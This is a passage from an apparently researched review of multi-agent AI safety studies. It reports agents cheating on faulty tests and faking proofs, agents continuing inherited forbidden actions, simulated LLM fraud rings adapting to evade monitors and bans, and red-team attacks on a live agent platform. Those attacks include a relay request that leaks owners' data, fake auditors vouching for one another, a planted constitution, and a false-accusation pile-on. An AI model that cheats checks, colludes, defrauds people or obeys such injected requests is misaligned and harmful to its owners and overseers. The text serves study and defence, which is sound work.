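Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning in the team chat, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the record beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

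Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating spreads. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

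That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the record, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours to agents. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have led some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty record. The rise to 30% also comes from a single programming problem. On the second problem Vaid gave the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

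Agents' responses to an accepted cheat varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they saw an accepted cheat. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Vaid notes that another study found the opposite order between a Claude and a GPT model, so resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

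Wiping an agent's memory may remove most of the habit of cheating. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a group working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents searching the library for techniques found the fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

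An attacker who controlled one contributor could exploit the same weakness. A filter for hostile messages would miss the attack, as it would miss a committed minority, because the contributor would submit only working code.

### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

Vaid's agents copied finished work, whereas the benchmark by Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested agents that inherited a task halfway through. It showed that agents rarely start unsafe work but often continue it. The researchers gave each agent a record of another agent's work that ended just before a forbidden action, and told it only to continue. They used a protected log to count only the forbidden actions that the new agent then carried out.

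| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 Flash completed 10% of forbidden actions when asked directly, but four times as many when another agent had prepared them. A test using only direct requests would have made it look fairly safe. Qwen3.8-27B obeyed nearly every direct request, so preparation by another agent could add little to its rate.

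The last step of the inherited record seems to matter most. When Wu and colleagues cut the record off earlier, DeepSeek-V4 Flash took no forbidden action in 60 attempts, although 22 of them timed out. GLM-5.3 Flash took six, all in the 22 cases where the shortened record still contained a complete command to a tool. These results suggest a simple precaution of removing pending commands when one agent hands work to another and making the new agent seek permission again. Wu and colleagues recommend fresh authorisation but did not test it.

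The benchmark covers only a single step from one agent to the next, and the unsafe work came from a modified model chosen because it rarely refuses. With 20 tasks and only one attempt at each per condition, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the figures for normal tasks do not show how often unsafe work starts by itself.

Wu and colleagues also found that evaluation runs that look separate can sometimes communicate. An operator who isolates an agent therefore has to test the separation, for example by checking whether a harmless marker written in one run can be read in another.

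## Fraud rings on a simulated social network

An attacker who controls several agents can make them work together. In a simulated fraud ring, ten malicious agents promoted one another's posts, shared information about possible victims and persuaded ordinary agents to send them money. The most successful ring defrauded 41 of 100 ordinary agents.

### The simulator

The ring operated on OASIS, an open-source simulator of platforms such as X and Reddit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the simulator with up to a million agents. A database stores every user, post, comment and follow. At each time step, the software activates some of the agents, and a recommender chooses which posts each one sees. The agent's model then picks from up to 21 actions, such as commenting, following someone or doing nothing. The recommender therefore affects which agents see each other's posts as much as the network's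 structure does. In the X version, it favours recent posts, posts that match an agent's interests and posts by authors with many followers.

Attackers can exploit a recommender using only permitted actions. The Reddit version ranks each post by

$$h = \log_{10}\left(\max(|u-d|, 1)\right) + \text{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

where $u$ and $d$ are its upvotes and downvotes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed moment in December 2005. A post with no votes scores 0. For a post from late 2024, one upvote raises the score to about 13,000 and one downvote lowers it to about −13,000, while going from one net upvote to a million adds only 6. A single accomplice can therefore lift a new post above every post that nobody has voted on.

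To check the simulator's realism, Yang, Zhang and colleagues replayed the spread of 198 real posts on X. The simulated curves differed from the real ones by about 30%. Posts reached roughly the right number of users, but through shorter chains of reposts than on X.

### From first contact to payment

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a financial-fraud benchmark built on OASIS. It covers 28 types of fraud from an existing classification, including fake lotteries, bogus charities, work-at-home schemes and romance scams. The benchmark contains 2,800 fraudulent posts written by DeepSeek-V3, 100 for each type. The main runs had 100 ordinary agents and ten malicious ones, which started with 140 of these posts.

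Most frauds end in private conversations, so the researchers added private messages to the simulator. They also gave each agent's profile a bank card, a PIN and a balance, and let ordinary agents transfer money, click links and submit personal details. A fraud could then have three stages: a public post or message that attracts a victim, a private conversation that builds trust, and a request for payment.

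In one successful fraud, a malicious agent offered a test of programming skills that supposedly led to well-paid work. It answered the victim's questions at length, invited the victim to an online seminar and only then asked for a "refundable" deposit of $49.99, which the victim paid. In a failed attempt, another agent asked for a $30 fee while the victim was still wary, and the victim broke off contact.

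The attacker controls the standing prompts of the ten malicious agents, which tell them to get as many other agents as possible to transfer money. The malicious agents can use only the platform's normal actions, and they act as often as the other agents. They cannot alter the recommender or another agent's prompt.

A victim who pays is deceived but not compromised. It doesn't go on to defraud others, so the number of attackers doesn't grow as it does in an infection. A committed minority doesn't grow either, but unlike its members, the ring's members can change what they say and plan together in private.

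### How the ring divides the work

The prompt gives the malicious agents a common goal but no individual roles. They can recognise accomplices' posts, message one another secretly and read one another's notes on which tactics worked.

In one run, an agent's advertisement for a dating coach attracted no attention. The agent privately asked an accomplice to like and repost the ad, and promised to promote the accomplice's next scam in return. The accomplice commented that the coaching had saved its own relationships. In other cases, a lead agent told accomplices to pose as relatives or officials to make a story more credible or urgent.

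Ren and colleagues tested 16 models as the fraud ring, while every ordinary agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B. They measured the share of private conversations between malicious and ordinary agents that ended in fraud and, as the collective outcome, the share of all ordinary agents defrauded by the end of the simulation.

| Model running the ring | Successful conversations | Ordinary agents defrauded |
|---|---|---|
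| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no reasoning) | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

In the last row, four agents lost money although no private conversation succeeded, possibly because they responded to public posts.

More capable models were generally better at fraud, but there were clear exceptions. The model with the highest general ability score, o4-mini, defrauded only 6% of agents. Few models refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3% of the time. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

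### What made fraud succeed

Cooperation more than doubled the share of agents defrauded. When Ren and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 agents from privately sharing information and planning together, that share fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of successful conversations fell from 60.2% to 35%. They made this comparison with only one model, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance successes in a few conversations.

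Blocking private channels may not stop every ring from coordinating. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a propaganda campaign in a population of 50 agents. Campaigners coordinated about as well when they only knew who their teammates were as when they made decisions together.

A ring's persuasive skill mattered less than the number of agents it reached. The Claude Sonnet 4 ring succeeded in a larger share of its conversations than the DeepSeek-R1 ring but defrauded fewer than half as many agents. The DeepSeek-R1 ring privately contacted 75 of the 100 ordinary agents, while the DeepSeek-V3 ring contacted 16.

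DeepSeek-R1 agents also wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o agents. Ren and colleagues explain that this activity kept giving the fraudulent posts new timestamps, so the recommender showed them more often. But activity alone was not enough for fraud to succeed. Qwen2.5-72B agents published more posts than DeepSeek-R1 agents but defrauded only 2% of the population.

Longer conversations were more dangerous. With DeepSeek-R1, 10.8% of conversations had succeeded after five rounds, 37.3% after 20 and 60.2% after 40. Ren and colleagues suggest that long conversations may wear down a model's ability to recognise fraud, but a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If 10.8% of the remaining victims paid in every block of five rounds, the total after 40 rounds would be

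$$1 - (1-0.108)^8 \approx 60\%$$

which matches the measured figure without any loss of vigilance. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same calculation predicts 58%, well below the measured 76.5%, so its victims may really have become easier to persuade.

The victims' model had an even larger effect. A ring of DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded 11% of agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, 4% of those on Qwen2.5-72B and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3.

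Larger populations lowered the share of agents defrauded only when the ring stayed the same size. Ten malicious agents defrauded 12 of 100 ordinary agents (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%). When the researchers increased both groups tenfold, the fraud spread more slowly at first but ended at a similar level, 16.5% compared with 18%.

### Warnings, bans and shared information

Ren and colleagues tested three defences. The table gives their results against a DeepSeek-V3 ring.

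| Defence | Successful conversations | Ordinary agents defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 15% |
| Warnings on posts and private chats | 50.0% | 10% |
| Detecting and banning malicious agents | 6.7% | 3% |
| All ordinary agents share information about fraud | 12.5% | 2% |

Halfway through each run, the software labelled every malicious post and added a safety warning to private chats with malicious agents. Although this assumes perfect detection, the warnings had little effect. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, they reduced the number of victims from ten to eight. Even the larger drop with the DeepSeek-V3 ring, from 15 victims to 10, may be partly chance, because that ring claimed 11, 12 or 15 victims in different experiments without any defence.

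The timing of the warnings also limited their effect. In another DeepSeek-V3 run, 13 of the 18 eventual victims had already lost money by step 50 of 100. Warnings from the start might work better.

Ren and colleagues interpret the rise in successful conversations from 45.8% to 50% as a sign that DeepSeek-V3 agents adapted to the warnings. The evidence for this is weak, because their counts of private contacts imply about 24 conversations in the run without warnings, so one more success would raise the rate by about four percentage points.

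Bans worked much better, cutting the number of victims from ten to two when the ring's agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A monitor running on DeepSeek-V3 summarised each agent's public posts and comments and judged whether the agent was committing fraud. The software then removed agents whose risk score passed a threshold.

In a separate test with five rounds of bans, the ring's remaining malicious agents saw what their banned accomplices had posted and revised their tactics. They decided to stop naming fake institutions, to repost less often and to spread a scam over a longer series of messages. The monitor's detection rate fell from about 90% to 75%. Ren and colleagues do not report how much money the remaining agents then obtained.

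One malicious agent escaped detection by posting mostly about art and charity, with an occasional plea for help with a brother's rent. An attacker could go further and keep everything suspicious in private messages, which the monitor does not read. The monitor also judges each agent's public record separately, unlike the graph monitors that score agents partly by their contacts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that reliably detecting collusion in simulated markets requires measures based on economic outcomes in addition to a language model acting as judge.

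The monitor banned no ordinary agents in ten runs, but these agents may have been unusually easy to recognize as harmless. The one that Ren and colleagues describe as an example posts about hiking and conservation. A real platform also has honest traders and fundraisers who ask strangers for money, and a monitor could easily mistake them for fraudsters.

For the third defence, the researchers prompted some or all ordinary agents to post warnings and tell others when they detected a fraud or fell for one. Prompting half of them worked almost as well as prompting all of them. If the prompt had only made the agents that received it more careful, prompting half should have had about half the effect, so this result suggests that the shared information also protected agents that had received no special prompt. Some ordinary agents also blocked and reported fraudsters without being told to.

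Ren and colleagues did not test how a ring would respond to this defence. Malicious agents could pose as concerned users and accuse honest ones, or post so many false alarms that others stop paying attention.

### Rings with and without a leader

An earlier study on the same simulator, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of organising a ring. It placed 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones, nearly all running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The ring spread false news in one setting and ran a dishonest online shop with fake reviews and purchases in the other. The study repeated each experiment ten times, so its results are less likely to be due to chance than those of the fraud benchmark.

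A centralised ring had a leader who monitored progress and assigned tasks, while each agent in a decentralised ring recognised its accomplices' posts and decided for itself whether to support them. Decentralised rings did more harm in both settings because their members tried a wider range of tactics, whereas agents under a leader behaved increasingly alike. Rings spread less false news when their members could not read one another's notes on what had worked.

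This result may depend on the weak model used for the leader. A more capable leader might assign better tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 agents, which formed the most successful fraud ring, sometimes organised themselves around a leader. In either case, removing an obvious leader would not be enough to stop a ring, since the other agents could continue without it.

Warnings worked better than bans in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, the reverse of the fraud benchmark's result. The way the study measured harm probably explains part of the difference. For false news, it counted likes, reposts and favourable comments, and the warning label carried an instruction not to like, share or comment on the post, so an agent that simply obeyed the label would reduce the measured harm. Financial fraud, by contrast, depends on private conversations, where the attacker can answer a victim's doubts.

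The GPT-4 detector that chose which agents to ban was 91% to 95% accurate, but a detector that flagged nobody would score 90%, because one agent in ten was malicious. The rings adapted to both the labels and the bans. After the labels were added, they published many more new posts and worded them more carefully. After bans, the remaining malicious agents imitated ordinary users, and the detector caught fewer of them.

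### What the results say about human victims

The attackers in these experiments are the same kind of system that a criminal could use, so the results are direct evidence that the tested models would follow a fraudulent prompt, coordinate and change tactics. The victims are stand-ins for people, so a figure such as 41% does not predict how many people a ring would defraud.

Changing only the victims' model moved the result from 11% to 1%, and there is no evidence about which model, if any, is as gullible as a person. A simulated victim also loses nothing that matters to it. Its prompt describes a personality and lists a money transfer among the possible actions, but does not tell it to protect its savings. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also simulates scams between models, cautions that real people react emotionally, can act outside the chat, and vary in vulnerability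 with age and financial literacy. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) notes that researchers disagree on whether language models can predict human responses well enough for such studies.

Simulations could make shared warnings look more effective than they would be among people. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that agents responded to an initial like on a comment much as people did. After an initial dislike, agents tended to dislike the comment too, while people were more likely to vote it back up. If the same holds for fraud, false praise might sway both groups similarly, but a neighbour's warning might influence agents more. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment used a small model and involved no money.

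A study with real people supports the broader concern about AI-run scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 22 volunteers to text two partners for a week, without telling them that one was a language-model agent. The volunteers trusted the agent more. On the last day, 46% (about ten people) installed an app the agent recommended, while 18% (about four) installed one the human partner recommended. The agent's app was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how many volunteers would have sent money. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners, who had only six hours of training, may have been less persuasive than professional scammers.

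Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Real operations go through the same three stages as the benchmark but divide the work by stage. Low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking, find targets and build trust over weeks or months, then hand the targets to senior specialists who extract the money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. All 34 people interviewed about AI after mid-2024 described daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported a fully automated scam, and they named cost as the main barrier to full automation.

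The benchmark's figures apply more directly to software that spends money on a user's behalf. If a company gives a Qwen2.5-32B assistant access to payments and lets strangers message it, that assistant resembles the benchmark's simulated victims. The company would still have to repeat the test with its own prompts and payment limits, because the benchmark's ordinary agents could transfer money without anyone else's approval.

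## Attacks on a live platform of more than 100 agents

Some agents that work for real people already share platforms where they can message one another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes four attacks on one such platform, a live internal one with more than 100 agents. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviewed 22 red-teaming studies that had released their materials, and only six tested systems of several agents.

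### How the platform differs from a simulation

Every agent on the platform acted for a human owner, and some owners had more than one. The agents ran on OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5 and had different instructions. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, exchanged currency and traded goods. By the time of the test, they had been conversing for weeks and had developed relationships and reputations.

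The platform already had some safeguards. Votes from other agents fed into a reputation score, and agents with low scores lost access to certain tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use tools only a limited number of times.

A live platform lets researchers study attacks on agents whose histories no experimenter scripted. However, they cannot restart it from the same state to compare runs with and without an attack, as they can with a simulated town, and the agents may remember the first attack during the second.

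### A request that agents forwarded

In the first attack, the attacker sent one agent a message describing a relay game. The rules were to look up its owner's private wallet data, send it back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

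This attack targeted individuals and spread from one agent to the next. Each agent gave away its own owner's data, and the attacker did not try to change any collective outcome. The message spread more slowly than the one in Lee and Tiwari's town, where the number of infected residents could double each turn. Here each agent forwarded the request to only one other, so reaching 100 agents would have taken at least 99 steps.

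A later Microsoft post, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), reports that such messages spread through more than 100 agents. The original account gives six agents and more than 100 model calls, so the later figure is probably a mistake.

### A false accusation

The second attack damaged an agent's reputation. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add comments. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the accusing agent. Some of the other agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the thread revealed the attacker's involvement.

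This was an attack on group dynamics because the attacker wanted to change what the group believed about one of its members. It could also have practical consequences on a platform where agents with low scores lose tools. But Microsoft Research does not report whether the accused agent's score fell, how many of the 42 agents the attacker had nudged, or how many comments an ordinary thread attracts. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the pile-on was spontaneous.

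### Three accounts that vouched for one another

John Douceur described Sybil attacks on computer networks in 2002. Language-model agents have an additional weakness, because they may accept agreement among several accounts as proof.

In Microsoft's third attack, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted the same agent about an invented audit, using different wording. Each also named the other two as colleagues who could confirm the audit, so an agent that checked with them was still asking the attacker.

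One victim received the three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps and message counts. Another victim ran a function that added the attacker's text to its standing instructions, which could have given the attacker lasting influence over it. Some agents refused, including one that replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied but does not say how many.

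The attacker targeted individuals here and used a fake group to persuade them. Voting rules that tolerate a few liars would not have helped, since they assume that an attacker cannot add members. A tester could send a single agent the same three messages from scripted accounts, so Microsoft Research seems to go too far in stating that testing agents in isolation cannot reproduce any of the four attacks. The pile-on does need other agents.

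### A request through an intermediary

In the fourth attack, the target agent held sensitive details about its owner, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker told an intermediary agent that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's set-up and report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target disclosed all four details, and the intermediary passed them on.

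This attack also targeted an individual, but the target had no contact with the attacker. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the questions came from a genuine agent that was trying to be useful.

Repeated trials suggest that such attacks often fail. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, run ten times with each of two sets of models. A student's agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to invite a target to a gathering and hide the student's role. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the full plan worked once. When the acquaintance's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the target accepted twice, but the student's role never stayed hidden.

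Splitting a request among several agents worked better. Five students' agents each asked a professor's agent about one weekday, and the attacker combined the answers. The attacker reconstructed the professor's week in 30% or 60% of runs, depending on the models. The professor's agent disclosed its availability and named calendar events in every run, and the attack failed only when the answers were recorded or passed on incorrectly. No single request looked suspicious, so only someone who could see all five conversations would have noticed the attack.

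### Warnings that other agents repeated

A few agents on Microsoft's platform began to defend the group without being told to. One often posted warnings about suspicious content, although its standing prompt told it only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research concludes that the norm spread through the network and made it more resistant to attacks.

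The shared wording is good evidence that the agents had picked up the manifesto's language, but weaker evidence that the manifesto caused the refusals, because some agents may have remembered the earlier attacks. A stronger test would repeat the attack on agents that had read the manifesto and on similar agents that hadn't.

Studies of Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, differ on whether agents can police themselves. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced norms. *Form Without Function* (2026) argues that Moltbook has the form of a social network but lacks the social participation that moderation depends on. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that humans can post through agents' accounts, so either pattern may partly reflect human behavior.

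A widely read post can also help an attacker. If agents adopt rules from a popular manifesto, an attacker could write one too.

### Six agents and a planted constitution

Another live test shows how an attacker can exploit shared rules. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited 20 researchers to try to break them. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory it could edit and access to a chat server. The population was much smaller than Microsoft's, but the agents had more power, including unrestricted command-line access to their machines. Humans initiated most of their actions, whereas Microsoft's agents acted on a timer.

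One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules of conduct. During one of these, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being told to. The researcher could have used the same document to control every agent that adopted it.

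Two agents in the same study resisted an attack for a poor reason. A researcher emailed them, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same chat account, and an impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. They then took each other's agreement as further support. Microsoft's Sybil victims also relied on a source that an attacker could control, and in their case the attacker did control it.

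A warning from one agent to another worked better. When a researcher asked two agents to move files, one refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later pointed out that both had received the same suspicious request, and the other said it would stop complying.

### Proposed safeguards

Microsoft Research proposes several safeguards but does not report testing any of them. The last column below gives a weakness of each safeguard, inferred from the attacks or from how the safeguard works.

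| Safeguard | Attack it could limit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hop limits, which cap how often agents can forward a message | The relay game | Each agent could forward the message to many others |
| Rate limits | The relay game and the pile-on | The intermediary needed only five messages |
| Quarantine of suspected spreaders | The relay game | Honest agents also forward messages |
| Checks that witnesses are independent | The three fake auditors | Agents with different owners can still repeat one false claim |
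| Records of where messages came from | The intermediary and the false accusation | They may reveal the attacker only after the harm |

A hop limit does little unless the platform also limits how many agents each one can contact. If every agent forwards a message to $k$ others and the platform allows $h$ hops, the message can reach at most

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^h$$

agents. With three hops and one new recipient each time, as in the relay game, that is four agents. With five recipients each time, it is 156, more than enough for a platform of 100.

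The limit on hops also has to be low. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the self-copying attacks in *AgentWorm* averaged more than four hops when they spread through links or add-on skills, and three when they spread through language alone. The tests stopped at five hops, so a limit of five would have made no difference in them. Software that blocked the harmful command still left some agents able to pass the attack on without showing any harm themselves.

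Counting hops is difficult when agents rewrite what they receive, as the intermediary in Microsoft's fourth attack did. The platform would have to record that the attacker's message prompted the intermediary's. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a system that breaks agents' messages into separate claims, records each claim's history and treats new claims as untrusted until it has verified them. Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent keep a signed record of its conversations that nobody can secretly alter. Investigators could then compare the records, but they would need permission to read private messages.

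Provenance checks can also block legitimate work. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested software that tracks where data came from and who authorised each action. The software blocked at least one operation in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks.

Signed identities would stop an attacker from impersonating an existing agent, but not from registering three new ones. An independence check would have to link accounts to their owners and count the three auditors as one witness. Even this check would not have stopped the false accusation if the 42 commenters belonged to different people.

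Telling agents to be careful is easier but probably insufficient. In *AgentWorm*, the most specific warning lowered attack success only from 65% to 37%.

### What single cases can and cannot show

A single success proves that an attack is possible. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often they lead to failure. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that an agent is secure, because a small change in method can make the same attack work. Several of their researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded in a new private channel.

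A single success is also weak evidence of how often an attack works, since an attack with a 5% success rate can still succeed on its only attempt. Microsoft's relay game provides somewhat stronger evidence, because all six agents complied. If their responses had been independent, this would suggest a compliance rate of at least about 60%, with 95% confidence. But the agents received the request from one another, and Microsoft Research does not report how many groups or wordings it tried. *AgentWorm* provides a much firmer estimate for the models and attacks it tested, with 63% of 2,250 trials succeeding.

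Repeated trials measure how often something happens but do not establish the cause on their own. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat each incident report as a claim about a cause and test it with a matched control. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The reported cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. The researchers rebuilt the incident in two versions, one with a shared database and one with a temporary database for tests. Current models deleted the data in about half the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one.

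The effect of the suspected cause $H$ on the harm $h$ is the difference

$$\tau = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where $do$ means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. Across 108 such replications, agents on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and at most 1% without it. In 51 of the replications, none of the five models caused the harm at all. Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 of those without any change, so a report can describe a mistake that newer models no longer make. This matters for Microsoft's results, which cover several generations of models without separate figures for each.

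Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a population. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation began to coordinate on a message board they had not been assigned, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. To test how the coordination began, the researchers ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and gave only half of them a key they all needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only copy in its place, none of the 70 agents posted. The experiment could not reproduce the later attack, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems.

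To test the false accusation in a comparable way, researchers could publish the same claim many times on copies of the platform, with and without the nudged votes and comments. If the pile-on appeared only with them, limiting coordinated votes might prevent it. If it also appeared without them, the platform would need a defence against the accusation itself.

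## Testing whether a simulation's result survives an attack

Comparing attacked and clean runs reveals an attack's effect only if researchers know how much clean runs differ from one another. Outcomes vary by chance even when every setting stays the same, and they can shift when researchers change a detail that looks irrelevant. In one test from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, rewriting an agent's instructions as a bullet list cut cooperation from 98% to 23%.

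### The same instructions in three formats

The first test setting was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.

Two agents running on the same model played each other, with 30 games per condition. The researchers kept the payoffs fixed and varied three parts of the prompt:

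- **Persona format:** plain text, a bullet list or a table, each telling the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive.
- **Description of the game:** neutral terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or terms of risk.
- **Memory format:** a table or a narrative of earlier rounds, with or without summary statistics.

The next table shows the largest change in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

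| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 3 | 3* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 9* | 14* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 1* |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of rounds with plain text, 97% with the table and 23% with the bullet list. The list and the table use almost the same words, so wording does not explain the difference. The software may have contributed to it, because it records an unreadable answer as a defection.

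The size of these effects depended on whether a model played another agent or a simple program. The researchers also had each model play four such programs, including one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Switching from plain text to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs and 75 points against another GPT-5.2 agent. Switching from plain text to the table changed it by 59 points against the programs and only 1 point against another GPT-5.2 agent. If attacks behave similarly, testing one agent alone could understate or overstate their effect on a group.

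The second setting was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds. The main collective outcome was how much agents interacted with others of the same opinion:

$$r = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{share expected by chance}}{1 - \text{share expected by chance}}$$

If chance alone would keep half of all interactions within the same opinion group and 70% actually stay there, $r$ is 0.4.

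Writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points lowered $r$ by 0.19 with GPT-5.2 and by less than 0.04 with the other three models. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time in both versions but often directed it at someone else. Raising the chance that an agent is active in a round from 30% to 50% increased $r$ by 0.07 to 0.11 in all four models. Letting agents remember four rounds instead of two increased $r$ by 0.06 to 0.09 in three of the models. Doubling the number of posts agents saw had little effect.

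An attack that raised $r$ by 0.1 would therefore look much like a change in how often agents post. A researcher who updated the simulation between the clean and attacked runs could mistake one for the other.

### Matching the audit to the claim

*The Butterfly Effect* measures the effect of a change as the difference between two averages:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{original}}$$

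Each $\bar{Y}$ is the outcome averaged over many runs of one set-up. An attack is another kind of change under this definition. Because both terms are averages, comparing one clean run with one attacked run cannot separate the attack's effect from chance.

How thorough an audit must be depends on the claim, the stakes and how open-ended the simulation is. Suppose rumours decide a vote in a simulated town. If researchers offer this only as an idea to explore, they should check that the result holds with new random seeds, reworded prompts and other models. If they claim to know why rumours have this effect, the explanation should also hold under other plausible designs, such as a different kind of memory. If a government will act on the result, the audit needs to cover more conditions and measure the effect more precisely. Open-ended simulations also need more checks than a game with two moves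 because they involve more design choices.

The researchers propose an audit card that records the claim, the changes tested and, before anyone sees the results, what would count as the claim surviving. The card separates changes that mean something in a real society, such as who holds the best-connected positions, from changes that do not, such as the use of bullet points. A result that depends on who holds those positions may still be true under stated conditions, but one that depends on bullet points reflects the software more than society.

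When the researchers audited their own GPT-5.2 simulations, their claim that cooperation was stable failed because of the bullet list. Their claim that an echo chamber had formed was inconclusive because they had not specified how high $r$ must be to count as one. A security test is inconclusive for the same reason if nobody defines a successful attack in advance.

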